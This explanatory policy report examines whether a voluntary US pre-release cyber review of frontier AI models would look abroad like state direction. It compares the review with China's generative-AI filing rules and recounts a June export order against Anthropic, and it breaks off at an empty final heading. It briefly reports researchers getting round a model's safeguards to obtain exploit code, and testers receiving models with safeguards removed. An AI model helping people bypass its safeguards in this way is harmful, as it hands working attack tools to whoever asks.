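# Would a US pre-release review of AI models be read abroad as state direction of AI development?

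## What is the US pre-release review, and how did it come about?

The US pre-release review is a voluntary arrangement under which AI developers let federal agencies examine their most capable models before release. President Donald Trump set it up with Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026. The review focuses on cybersecurity. The agencies want to know how good a new model is at finding and exploiting software flaws, and they want the people who defend important systems to have early access to it. Officials finished the detailed rules, which they call the framework, by the start of August and have not published them.

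One worry is that China could cite the review as proof that Washington directs its AI industry, and that people abroad would believe it. State direction here means a government deciding what companies develop or release, as distinct from inspecting their products, advising them or buying from them. Whether the review counts as state direction therefore depends largely on what the agencies do under the order, and press accounts have muddled at least one relevant fact.

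### What testing before release involves

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, so a model can fall well behind the frontier within months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed: customers send requests to the company's servers and never receive a copy of the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. A company can restrict a closed model after release, but no one can recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

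The main federal testing body has been the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards against dangerous requests reduced or removed. This lets testers see what a model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The stated products of this work are information for the government and voluntary improvements by developers. As NIST describes them, CAISI's agreements do not give it the power to hold back a model's release.

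### From the 2024 agreements to the June order

Testing of this kind began under President Joe Biden. His executive order of October 2023 required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) noted in its report on Trump's order. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to major new models before and after their public release. It would also work closely with its British counterpart, another government body, to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

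Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but the testing agreements continued. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *US to assess new AI models before their release* (The Star, 2026) reports that officials said these built on the Biden-era partnerships, which the Trump administration had renegotiated. It also cites a New York Times report that the White House was discussing an executive order on review procedures for new models.

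The administration had come in promising to leave AI companies alone, but it was now considering a formal review, mainly because of Mythos, a model Anthropic unveiled in April 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early version had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's own makers, across the major operating systems and web browsers. Instead of releasing Mythos to the public, Anthropic gave a controlled group of companies access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems first. OpenAI was also giving selected businesses and governments early access to its latest models for cyber defence. A law firm's summary, Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, names both OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos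 as catalysts for the order. Companies were therefore already releasing models in stages, starting with trusted defenders, before the government made this its policy.

The order took some weeks to draft, and the main dispute was over how long the government would have a model before launch. Gold and Holmes's *White House postpones executive order on AI* reports that one version allowed up to 90 days, while some of the companies wanted about 14. Tom's Hardware mentions reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory. After several postponements, the White House scheduled the signing for the afternoon of 21 May, but Trump called it off that day. He said that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the text, that it could have been "a blocker", and that the United States was ahead of China and he did not want to endanger its lead. CGTN reports that David Sacks, the venture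 capitalist who had been Trump's AI czar, played a part. It says White House staff had believed that Sacks supported the order, and the objection about the race with China surprised them. By then the Commerce Department's website no longer carried the announcement of CAISI's May agreements.

Twelve days later Trump signed a version with a window of up to 30 days. It is hard to tell how much else changed, because the White House never released the draft he had turned down. Anthropic and OpenAI both called the signed order an important step. On the same day, OpenAI also published a paper asking for a stricter review, including mandatory testing of the most powerful models by CAISI and independent audits, as The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports.

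### What section 3 of the order provides

Most of Executive Order 14409 concerns the defence of government networks and other important systems. The review is in section 3, which takes up less than a page of the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the government 60 days to build the process. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the country's signals intelligence service) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had the lead. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, only had to be consulted. This was a change from the earlier agreements, in which the companies dealt with a civilian measurement agency.

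The agencies must first develop a classified benchmark for models' advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold on it. A model past the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Only cyber capabilities count, so a model with alarming biology capabilities but mediocre hacking skills would not be covered. The order gives no number for the threshold, and because the benchmark is classified, outsiders cannot work out which models qualify. The agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

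The rest is a three-part offer to developers. A company can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets the definition. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before its planned release of the model "to other trusted partners", under protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The company can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order does not define a trusted partner, but it separately directs CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such models where appropriate, so organizations like these might be among the partners.

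The phrase about other trusted partners matters because news reports have often given the wrong end point for the 30 days. *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, an AFP story in The Standard, says developers submit models 30 days before public release, and CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* leaves the same impression. Under the order, the period ends earlier, when the developer releases the model to other trusted partners. If a developer planned to give a covered model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 October, the government's access would begin on 1 September at the earliest. The public might get the model a week or three months after the partners do, since the order doesn't set that interval. The mistake makes the review seem timed to the public launch and leaves out the middle stage, the only one in which the order gives officials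 a part in deciding who receives a model.

The section ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. The White House repeated the point in its summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, and added that the administration was not in the business of picking winners and losers. The disclaimer gives up little legal authority. The legal analysis site Just Security points out that the president could not have created a licensing system through this order anyway, because he would have needed a new law from Congress or an existing statute, and the order invokes none. The disclaimer also covers only section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws and denies anyone a right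 to enforce the order in court, so a company that felt coerced could not sue based on the disclaimer.

The order sets no passing standard, no procedure for what happens if testers find something alarming, and no penalty for developers that don't take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an explainer for members of Congress, lists more practical gaps. The order came with no new money, and a voluntary review would miss models if major developers declined, if the criteria were too narrow or if the time allowed was too short.

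### The framework that nobody outside has read

The government restricted access to new models before the rules were ready. In June it suspended foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, a move the Brennan Center (2026) called a chaotic ban. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, its GPT-5.6 models would go at first only to a limited number of organisations the government had vetted. That restricted stage lasted about two weeks, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026).

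According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, a White House official said the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details as of the morning of 4 August. Officials briefed those four companies, Nvidia and Microsoft that day. They told the companies that the government would not publish the framework but would hold a public event later in the month to promote it. Semafor found people in the industry worried that companies that had not been briefed would not opt in to something they knew so little about.

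Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes mostly from people who attended the meeting or heard about it. The fullest account is Ramkumar's (2026) Wall Street Journal article, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. His sources said that the framework applies to closed American models with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and hacking, and that open-weight models from American companies are exempt. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the same exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. In practice, the framework covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and Musk's SpaceX might not have to take part. People briefed on the framework thought that companies and officials could interpret "state-of-the-art" differently. Ramkumar writes that makers of covered models would "have to voluntarily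 submit" them, which shows how hard the arrangement is to describe. Industry executives told the Journal that skipping the review would be risky, especially if a safety problem came to light afterwards.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, has tried to get the text through the Freedom of Information Act. It filed a request on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September, according to the group's own account, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). It first obtained 132 pages from the White House science office, which it passed to the critic and cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. He found almost everything blacked out, apart from signs that the office's director and the US chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces some of the pages.

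In its second response, the government gave more information but released no records. The two sides had agreed on a narrower request in September, but on 30 October the government still refused to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It did have to supply an index of what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a report on a small news site, says the index lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, all of which the government considers exempt. One is the framework, a seven-page Word file titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July. Another is a draft of the executive order from 24 May, three days after Trump refused to sign. The government offered that draft as its record on the legal authority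 for the framework.

The other 28 are emails to AI developers, plus one letter from the Commerce Department, identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. They date from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's announcement about GPT-5.6, to 17 September, so officials were already clearing partners five weeks before the framework existed. The government says it withheld them because the names come from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director. That suggests that companies propose their own customers and the government approves them, but this is an inference from a description of the withheld emails, and the index does not show whether officials ever rejected a name.

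Almost as little is known about which developers take part. CBS News reported on 10 September that developers don't have to disclose that they took part or what the testers found. The clearest case is OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company submitted its model Astra for review. The emails in the index went to "labs" in the plural, so OpenAI was probably not the only participant. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have testing agreements with CAISI, but this does not prove that they have used the framework. It is also not public whether a developer in the review may show its model to a foreign government, a question that Conner (2026) raised in October in *The Many Open Questions*. The answer matters to Britain, whose testers were part of the plan in 2024.

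### Developments up to December 2026

On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. An order of the same day requires the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the four layers of control the companies promised: internal monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board to oversee both. Trump called this self-policing. The accord is voluntary, includes no government test, and does not replace the review.

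Officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, all signers of the accord, on 3 December, and the White House said afterwards that the companies would each have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump set up in October, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI in early February.

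CAISI has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and it has stopped publishing its research, as the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. If that is right, the civilian body that began the testing is now closer to the president than it was when the companies first signed up.

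No statute governs any of this. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the start of December the Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, the House bill closest to a general law on frontier models, was still reworking it, and her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. The bill would require the largest developers to test their models and submit to outside evaluators. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, and only if the Commerce Department persuaded a federal judge.

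## What exactly is the worry, and who has voiced it?

The worry about appearances bundles together four claims, and any one of them could be true while the others are false.

- The propaganda claim: Chinese officials and state media would describe the review as state direction, either to excuse China's own controls on AI or to accuse the United States of hypocrisy.
- The reaction claim: China's leaders would believe that Washington directs its AI companies, and would respond by racing harder or by tightening control of their own.
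- The trust claim: allies and customers abroad would trust American models less because the government had examined them.
- The precedent claim: the review would make government approval of AI models look normal everywhere.

Beijing could make the accusation without believing it. Foreign customers could lose confidence after reading American newspapers, even without any Chinese coverage. Other governments might copy the review because they admired it, in which case the precedent claim would be true and the trust claim would probably be false.

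No US official appears to have predicted in public that China would describe the review as state direction. The worry is mostly an inference from American critics' comparisons with Chinese practice, foreign complaints about a different US decision in June, and a general sense of how Beijing argues.

### The propaganda claim

For this claim to hold, Chinese officials or state media would have to describe the review as the government deciding what companies may build or release, and use that description to defend China's system or attack America's. Statements from the foreign ministry, Chinese diplomats at the United Nations or the main state outlets would count as evidence if they were about the review rather than chip controls or some other grievance. Coverage that described the review as voluntary or too weak would count against the claim.

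Since 2023, China has required public-facing generative AI services to undergo security assessments and register with the government, and American critics cite those rules as a standard example of state control. If the US introduced its own review, China could deflect that criticism more easily by accusing the US of the same thing.

Chinese diplomats have mostly been making a different case, though. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a series of Chinese proposals since 2023 that present the country as a provider of public goods, especially to developing countries. Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) that Trump's "helter-skelter approach" to regulation helps China portray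 itself as the responsible actor. With that message, China probably gains more by calling American policy reckless or selfish than by complaining that Washington supervises its companies too closely.

Jake Sotiriadis, a retired Air Force intelligence officer, gave the warning that sounds most like the propaganda claim, but it is also about something else. He wrote in the Washington Examiner's *America’s AI edge is trust. China is betting we’ll squander it* (2026) that the United States risked "validating Beijing's narrative", by which he meant that America is an unreliable supplier which restricts access while China offers openness. One early Chinese reading of the order, Fudan University's *The Boundaries of “Voluntary”* (2026), makes no accusation and treats the order as a limited compromise between security officials and industry.

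### The reaction claim

For the review to change Chinese policy, China's leaders would have to conclude in private, not just allege in public, that Washington directs its AI companies. The review would have to be what convinced them, even though they already had export controls, military contracts and much else to go on. They would then have to act on that conclusion. The best evidence would be a Chinese policy document or a leader's speech that cited the review as a reason for new spending or new controls. A change already under way before June 2026 would be weak evidence.

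The timing of a foreign measure can wrongly suggest that it is a reaction to US model review. On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The proposals cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access to them through an online programming interface. This tightening fits the reaction claim, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) links it to national security and competition with Washington in general.

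*How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, published by Tech Policy Press in July, describes China as moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting them to approved users. It attributes this to Chinese leaders' fear that the United States could use such models to attack Chinese networks. If that is right, those leaders are responding to what the models can do, and might well have done the same even if no American agency had ever tested one.

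The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* comes closer to the claim. It proposes that the two countries discuss release thresholds and model evaluation before security officials on both sides decide that "unilateral state control is the only safe path". But it dates America's "soft-nationalization path" back at least to Biden's 2023 order, so the June review is at most one step in a longer trend.

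The review could also alarm Beijing even if officials there don't see it as state direction. The NSA spies on foreign governments, and the review can give US agencies early access to the American models that are best at hacking. A Chinese security official could accept that the companies take part voluntarily and decide for themselves what to release, and still want China to catch up faster.

### The trust claim

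Lance Ulanoff, a technology journalist, has come closest to stating this claim about the review itself. In TechRadar's *The Trump White House is ready to regulate AI*, written just after Trump signed the order, he said that it was highly unusual for a government outside China to vet commercial software. He wondered whether "global partners" would soon be "looking sideways" at American models. He was thinking of political interference, in which officials might search a model for answers that contradicted the government's line and demand changes before release.

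A foreign buyer would reject a model because of the review only if the buyer had an acceptable alternative and knew that US agencies had examined the model. The buyer would also have to suspect that the agencies had altered it, kept quiet about weaknesses they found, or gained the power to withdraw it. Tenders, security guidance or cancelled contracts that mentioned the review would be direct evidence that buyers react this way, while buyers treating government testing as a point in a model's favour would be evidence against it.

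Most of the foreign distrust on record comes from an export-control order rather than from pre-release review. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, and the government did not fully lift the controls until 30 June. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode as a reason never to depend on one option. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026), Cameron Kerry argued that the cut-off treated allies as adversaries. He was acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden's leaks about NSA surveillance appeared in 2013, and he expected similar damage this time. The Council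 on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* likewise blames erratic restrictions for the loss of US credibility abroad. All three were reacting to a government order that cut off products people were already using. The review does not do that, although a foreign customer may not care which legal instrument was involved.

The same is true of the closest thing to an official statement of the worry, a letter of 3 August from Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators. They warned that companies and governments might turn to Chinese models if they saw American ones as subject to "a black-box U.S. Government process" (Sen. Gillibrand's office, 2026). Their main examples were the cut-off and the restricted launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They did not object to reviewing models, and asked for a public framework set by law. They feared that American models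 would look unreliable, and nothing in the letter suggests that they expected anyone to see American companies as arms of the state.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* is one of the few American commentaries to connect foreign opinion with the framework itself. The article is about presidential power, and it complains only in passing that the secret framework offers "no comfort" to allies or even adversaries.

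Some foreign officials have complained about being left out. Kerry heard diplomats complain that Anthropic's Project Glasswing at first admitted only American participants. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) mentions that Europeans were frustrated at being excluded from some testing arrangements. Officials who want to take part in the testing presumably don't think it compromises the models.

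Bresnick told Gioino that companies choose Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and easy to adapt. A shift towards those models would therefore not by itself show that trust in American ones had fallen.

### The precedent claim

For this claim to be true, a voluntary US review would first have to become de facto licensing, meaning that developers could not in practice refuse it. Other governments would then have to copy it, or the United States would have to stop objecting when they imposed approval requirements of their own. Foreign laws or ministers' speeches that cited the American review would support the claim. Approval rules that a country adopted before June 2026 would not, so China's registration system, which is several years older, does not count as evidence.

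Many people think the domestic step has already happened. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, calls the arrangement a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls it "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it in some ways worse than a formal one, because companies have no published standard to meet and nowhere to appeal. The Center for American Progress, on the left, largely agrees. Their evidence is mostly the cut-off and the GPT-5.6 launch, so it shows more about what the administration will do to AI companies than about what the review requires of them.

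Others see the groundwork for stricter regulation. Just Security's *What Trump AI EO Got Right* describes the classified benchmark as scaffolding that a mandatory system would need. According to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Sam Liccardo's office, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked the Commerce Department to explain its action against Anthropic. They feared the action could set a precedent for regulating frontier models. Compliance Week, a trade publication, doubts that Washington will copy Beijing's rules but writes that "both governments now hold the same control point".

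How the practice would then spread abroad is less clear. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests one route. It describes "securitisation", which means recasting an issue as a threat so urgent that it justifies exceptional measures and letting fewer people make the decisions. A government that saw the US treat frontier models this way might feel free to do the same. It might equally copy only the testing, which Britain was already doing in 2024, and leave release decisions to the companies.

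### Critics who compare the review with Chinese practice

The comparison with China came before the order. On 7 May, when the plan was known only from a newspaper report, Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, attacked it in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), which presents the history of China's algorithm registry as a warning. China required internet platforms to register their algorithms from 2022 and extended the system to generative AI services in 2023. By his account, regulators meant registration to be a light requirement, but then began to withhold approval until models conformed to "core socialist values".

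Loesel feared the same drift in America. He argued that an agency that starts by asking whether a model will help to build cyber weapons could end by asking why the model disagrees with federal policy. His concern was the harm to American developers and American speech, and he says nothing about what foreigners would think. He did not object to voluntary testing, and he supported a proposal that developers share new models with CAISI a few weeks before release. The order Trump signed is close to that proposal but gives the NSA the central role.

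Carvao (2026) is more measured in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, an article about CAISI's May agreements first published by Forbes on 6 May. He writes that the US and China are not adopting the same regime, since China's is tied to censorship and political control, but that "the institutional pattern is similar". Both governments want to see powerful models early because enforcement after release may come too late. He thinks the American version could drift into licensing unless it stays narrow and transparent.

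Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has disputed that the review is voluntary. When Trump signed the order, Thierer called it a win for "the continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and said that such orders could let officials extend their control to content (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). In August he told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Neither remark mentions China, but a Chinese spokesman could quote both, and American critics may become the most convenient source for the accusation of state direction.

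The White House answered the domestic charge on the day of the signing. In a social media post quoted in CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*, it said, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," arguing that such overreach would chill free speech and innovation. That denial leaves room for the government to oversee the strongest models. It was also aimed at Americans and did not address the worries a buyer in Jakarta or Berlin might have about the NSA.

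### The objection about speed

The most influential argument in May was about competition with China, not how a review would look abroad. David Sacks telephoned Trump on the morning the AI executive order was due to be signed. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, he passed on industry fears that a voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American development and let China take the lead. Trump said he scrapped the signing to protect the US lead over China, Dang and Quaggin report in *Trump scraps signing AI executive order to keep ‘lead’ over China*.

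Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, accepted that the draft's 90-day window was a real drawback, and cited a recent three-month period in which developers had released six models. At that rate, if every model qualified and every developer allowed the full period, about six models would have been in review at any one time under the draft, and about two would be under the final 30-day window. According to Fudan University's account, which draws on Axios, Sacks helped secure both the shorter window and the ban on mandatory licensing.

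He kept up the argument afterwards. In late June he warned that restricting access to the best American models would undercut Trump's own strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). In September he argued against an agreement with China to slow AI development, saying it would "hand the whole ball game to China", as the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reported.

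Release dates and the gap between American and Chinese models would show whether Sacks is right about the review, regardless of how it is seen abroad. The perception worry is separate and could hold even if the review took a single afternoon. The remedies differ too. A shorter window would save time but give a suspicious foreign customer no new information, while publishing the framework would inform the customer without making the tests any faster. Sometimes the two aims conflict. A private call between a chief executive and the White House is about the quickest form of review, but it looks far more like state direction than a published procedure with a deadline does.

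## Does the review amount to state direction?

An accusation of state direction is easier to answer if it is false. Three tests that courts and trade lawyers use to decide whether a company is acting for a government help here, although none was written with AI models in mind. China's approval system for AI services is another useful comparison. The review also has to be considered alongside the US government's other actions. Since the summer of 2025, the government has bought shares in technology firms, shut one AI developer out of military supply chains and forced the same developer to withdraw its best models.

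### Legal tests for when a company acts for a state

The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, sets out the most general test in Article 8 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state is responsible for the conduct of private people if they act "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" that state in carrying it out. The instructions, direction or control must concern the particular act. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had trained, armed and financed the contra rebels, but did not hold it responsible for their abuses because it had not had effective control of the operations in which they committed them. Under the commission's commentary, a state is also not responsible for a company's conduct merely because it founded or owns the company.

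Trade law also has tests for state direction, because World Trade Organization (WTO) rules on subsidies cover money from governments and from any "public body". In a dispute called DS379, China challenged American duties on steel pipe, tyres and other goods. The US Commerce Department had treated Chinese state-owned suppliers as public bodies mainly because the state held most of their shares. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected that reasoning in 2011 and held that a public body must possess, exercise or be vested with governmental authority. Majority state ownership is evidence of that authority but does not prove it. The Appellate Body did accept the label for China's state-owned commercial banks, where Commerce had better evidence that they carried out government policy. The same agreement covers the actions of private companies only if a government "entrusts or directs" them, and WTO judges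 have said that encouragement alone is not enough. In DS379, China argued for the narrow definition of a public body and the United States for the broad one, so a Chinese lawyer who called OpenAI an arm of the state because of its close contacts with officials would be contradicting China's position.

The third test comes from the US Commerce Department, which can block transactions in information technology from companies "subject to the jurisdiction or direction" of a foreign adversary, such as China or Russia. The definition covers anyone who acts at an adversary's order or request. It also covers any company that has its headquarters in an adversary's territory, is incorporated under its laws, or is subject to its power to decide important matters, even if the adversary has never used that power.

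The Commerce rule is much broader than the other two tests. Article 8 and the WTO test depend on what a government has done or what authority it has handed over, while the Commerce rule requires only that a government could act. If China copied the wording and applied it to American firms, every AI developer based in the United States would qualify, and would have qualified years before anyone proposed a review, so the review changes nothing under that test. But a foreign ministry deciding whether to run its hospitals on an American model is probably applying something like the Commerce rule, because it is concerned about what Washington could do to the supplier next year.

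### How China's filing system works

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not to companies that use a model only internally or only for customers abroad. The duty to file applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", which in practice means almost any public chatbot. A company that builds its product on another company's filed model usually needs only a lighter registration with the provincial authorities.

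The developer first carries out or commissions a security assessment. It then submits a file to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. The file describes the training data, the rules given to the people who labelled it, the list of blocked keywords, and the test questions and results. Officials also put questions to the model themselves. If they are satisfied, they pass the file to the national office in Beijing, which examines it again and issues a filing number that the service must display. The process often takes months.

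Since 1 November 2025 the criteria have come from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", including inciting people to subvert state power and damaging the country's image. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringements of individual rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine.

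The developer must keep at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks, and at least 90 percent of the answers to a sample of 1,000 or more must be acceptable. It also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. In samples of at least 300 from each set, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and may refuse at most 5 percent of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a developer cannot pass by having the model refuse all political questions.

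The letters GB/T mark a *recommended* Chinese standard. Compliance is officially voluntary, but regulators judge developers' filings against the standard, so in practice developers have little choice but to follow it. The label a government puts on a document is therefore weak evidence of whether companies can ignore it, in the United States as well as in China.

A developer whose filing fails cannot lawfully offer the service to the public. Regulators can return a filing for corrections, and they can order an unfiled service to suspend operations. Approval is common, however, and the Cyberspace Administration had 302 services on its list of completed filings at the end of 2024. The system controls what reaches the public and requires models to give politically acceptable answers, but it does not dictate what Chinese companies research.

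### The two systems compared

| | China's filing system | US pre-release review |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Mandatory under the 2023 measures | Voluntary under Executive Order 14409 |
| Trigger | A public service in mainland China that could influence opinion or mobilise people | Cyber capabilities above a classified threshold; open-weight American models are reportedly exempt |
| Content examined | Answers, training data and filters, with political content first | Ability to find and exploit software flaws |
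| Examiner | Provincial and national offices of the internet regulator | Security agencies; the director of the NSA decides which models are covered |
| Consequence of refusal | No lawful public launch; regulators can suspend the service | None in the order |
| Publicity | Rules, standard and list of filed services are public; individual test results are not | Framework, benchmark, participants and results are all unpublished |

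The Chinese and American reviews differ greatly in legal force and content. Chinese officials check what a model tells people about their government, and nothing in the American order gives anyone a reason to run a similar check. But the United States is less open about its review. Anyone can buy the Chinese standard and count the questions, whereas foreigners have to take the NSA's word that it looks only at hacking skills.

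The row on refusal deserves the most suspicion because the government has other powers, and it used one ten days after Trump signed.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small number of organisations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government was among the bodies that spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an Axios report in which one official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

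Three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it, effective immediately, to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not screen out foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

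The government and Anthropic disagree about whether the danger was real. The government acted on a report from researchers at Amazon, who had got round Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code exploiting one. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration's position was that Anthropic had not taken the warning seriously. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested, including older and weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of this, but the government has published nothing to contradict it.

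#### The legal basis

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a company privately that a transaction now needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department sends such letters fairly regularly, typically to stop chip makers from supplying particular Chinese buyers. Commerce had never used one to cut off every foreigner from a product.

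Lutnick relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also relied on a regulation against exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for using that regulation. But the regulation is an odd foundation for the order, because it concerns a short list of hostile countries and the order applied equally to Canadians.

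A more basic question is whether using a chatbot from abroad is an export at all. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never receives the model. The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown adds that a bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its drafters thought the department lacked that power.

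The government's best answer is probably distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. If a Chinese laboratory can extract the technology this way, access begins to look like a transfer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument and finds it weak. Engineers can also laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner that version as a release of the technology.

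The government also made the decision quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

#### How it ended

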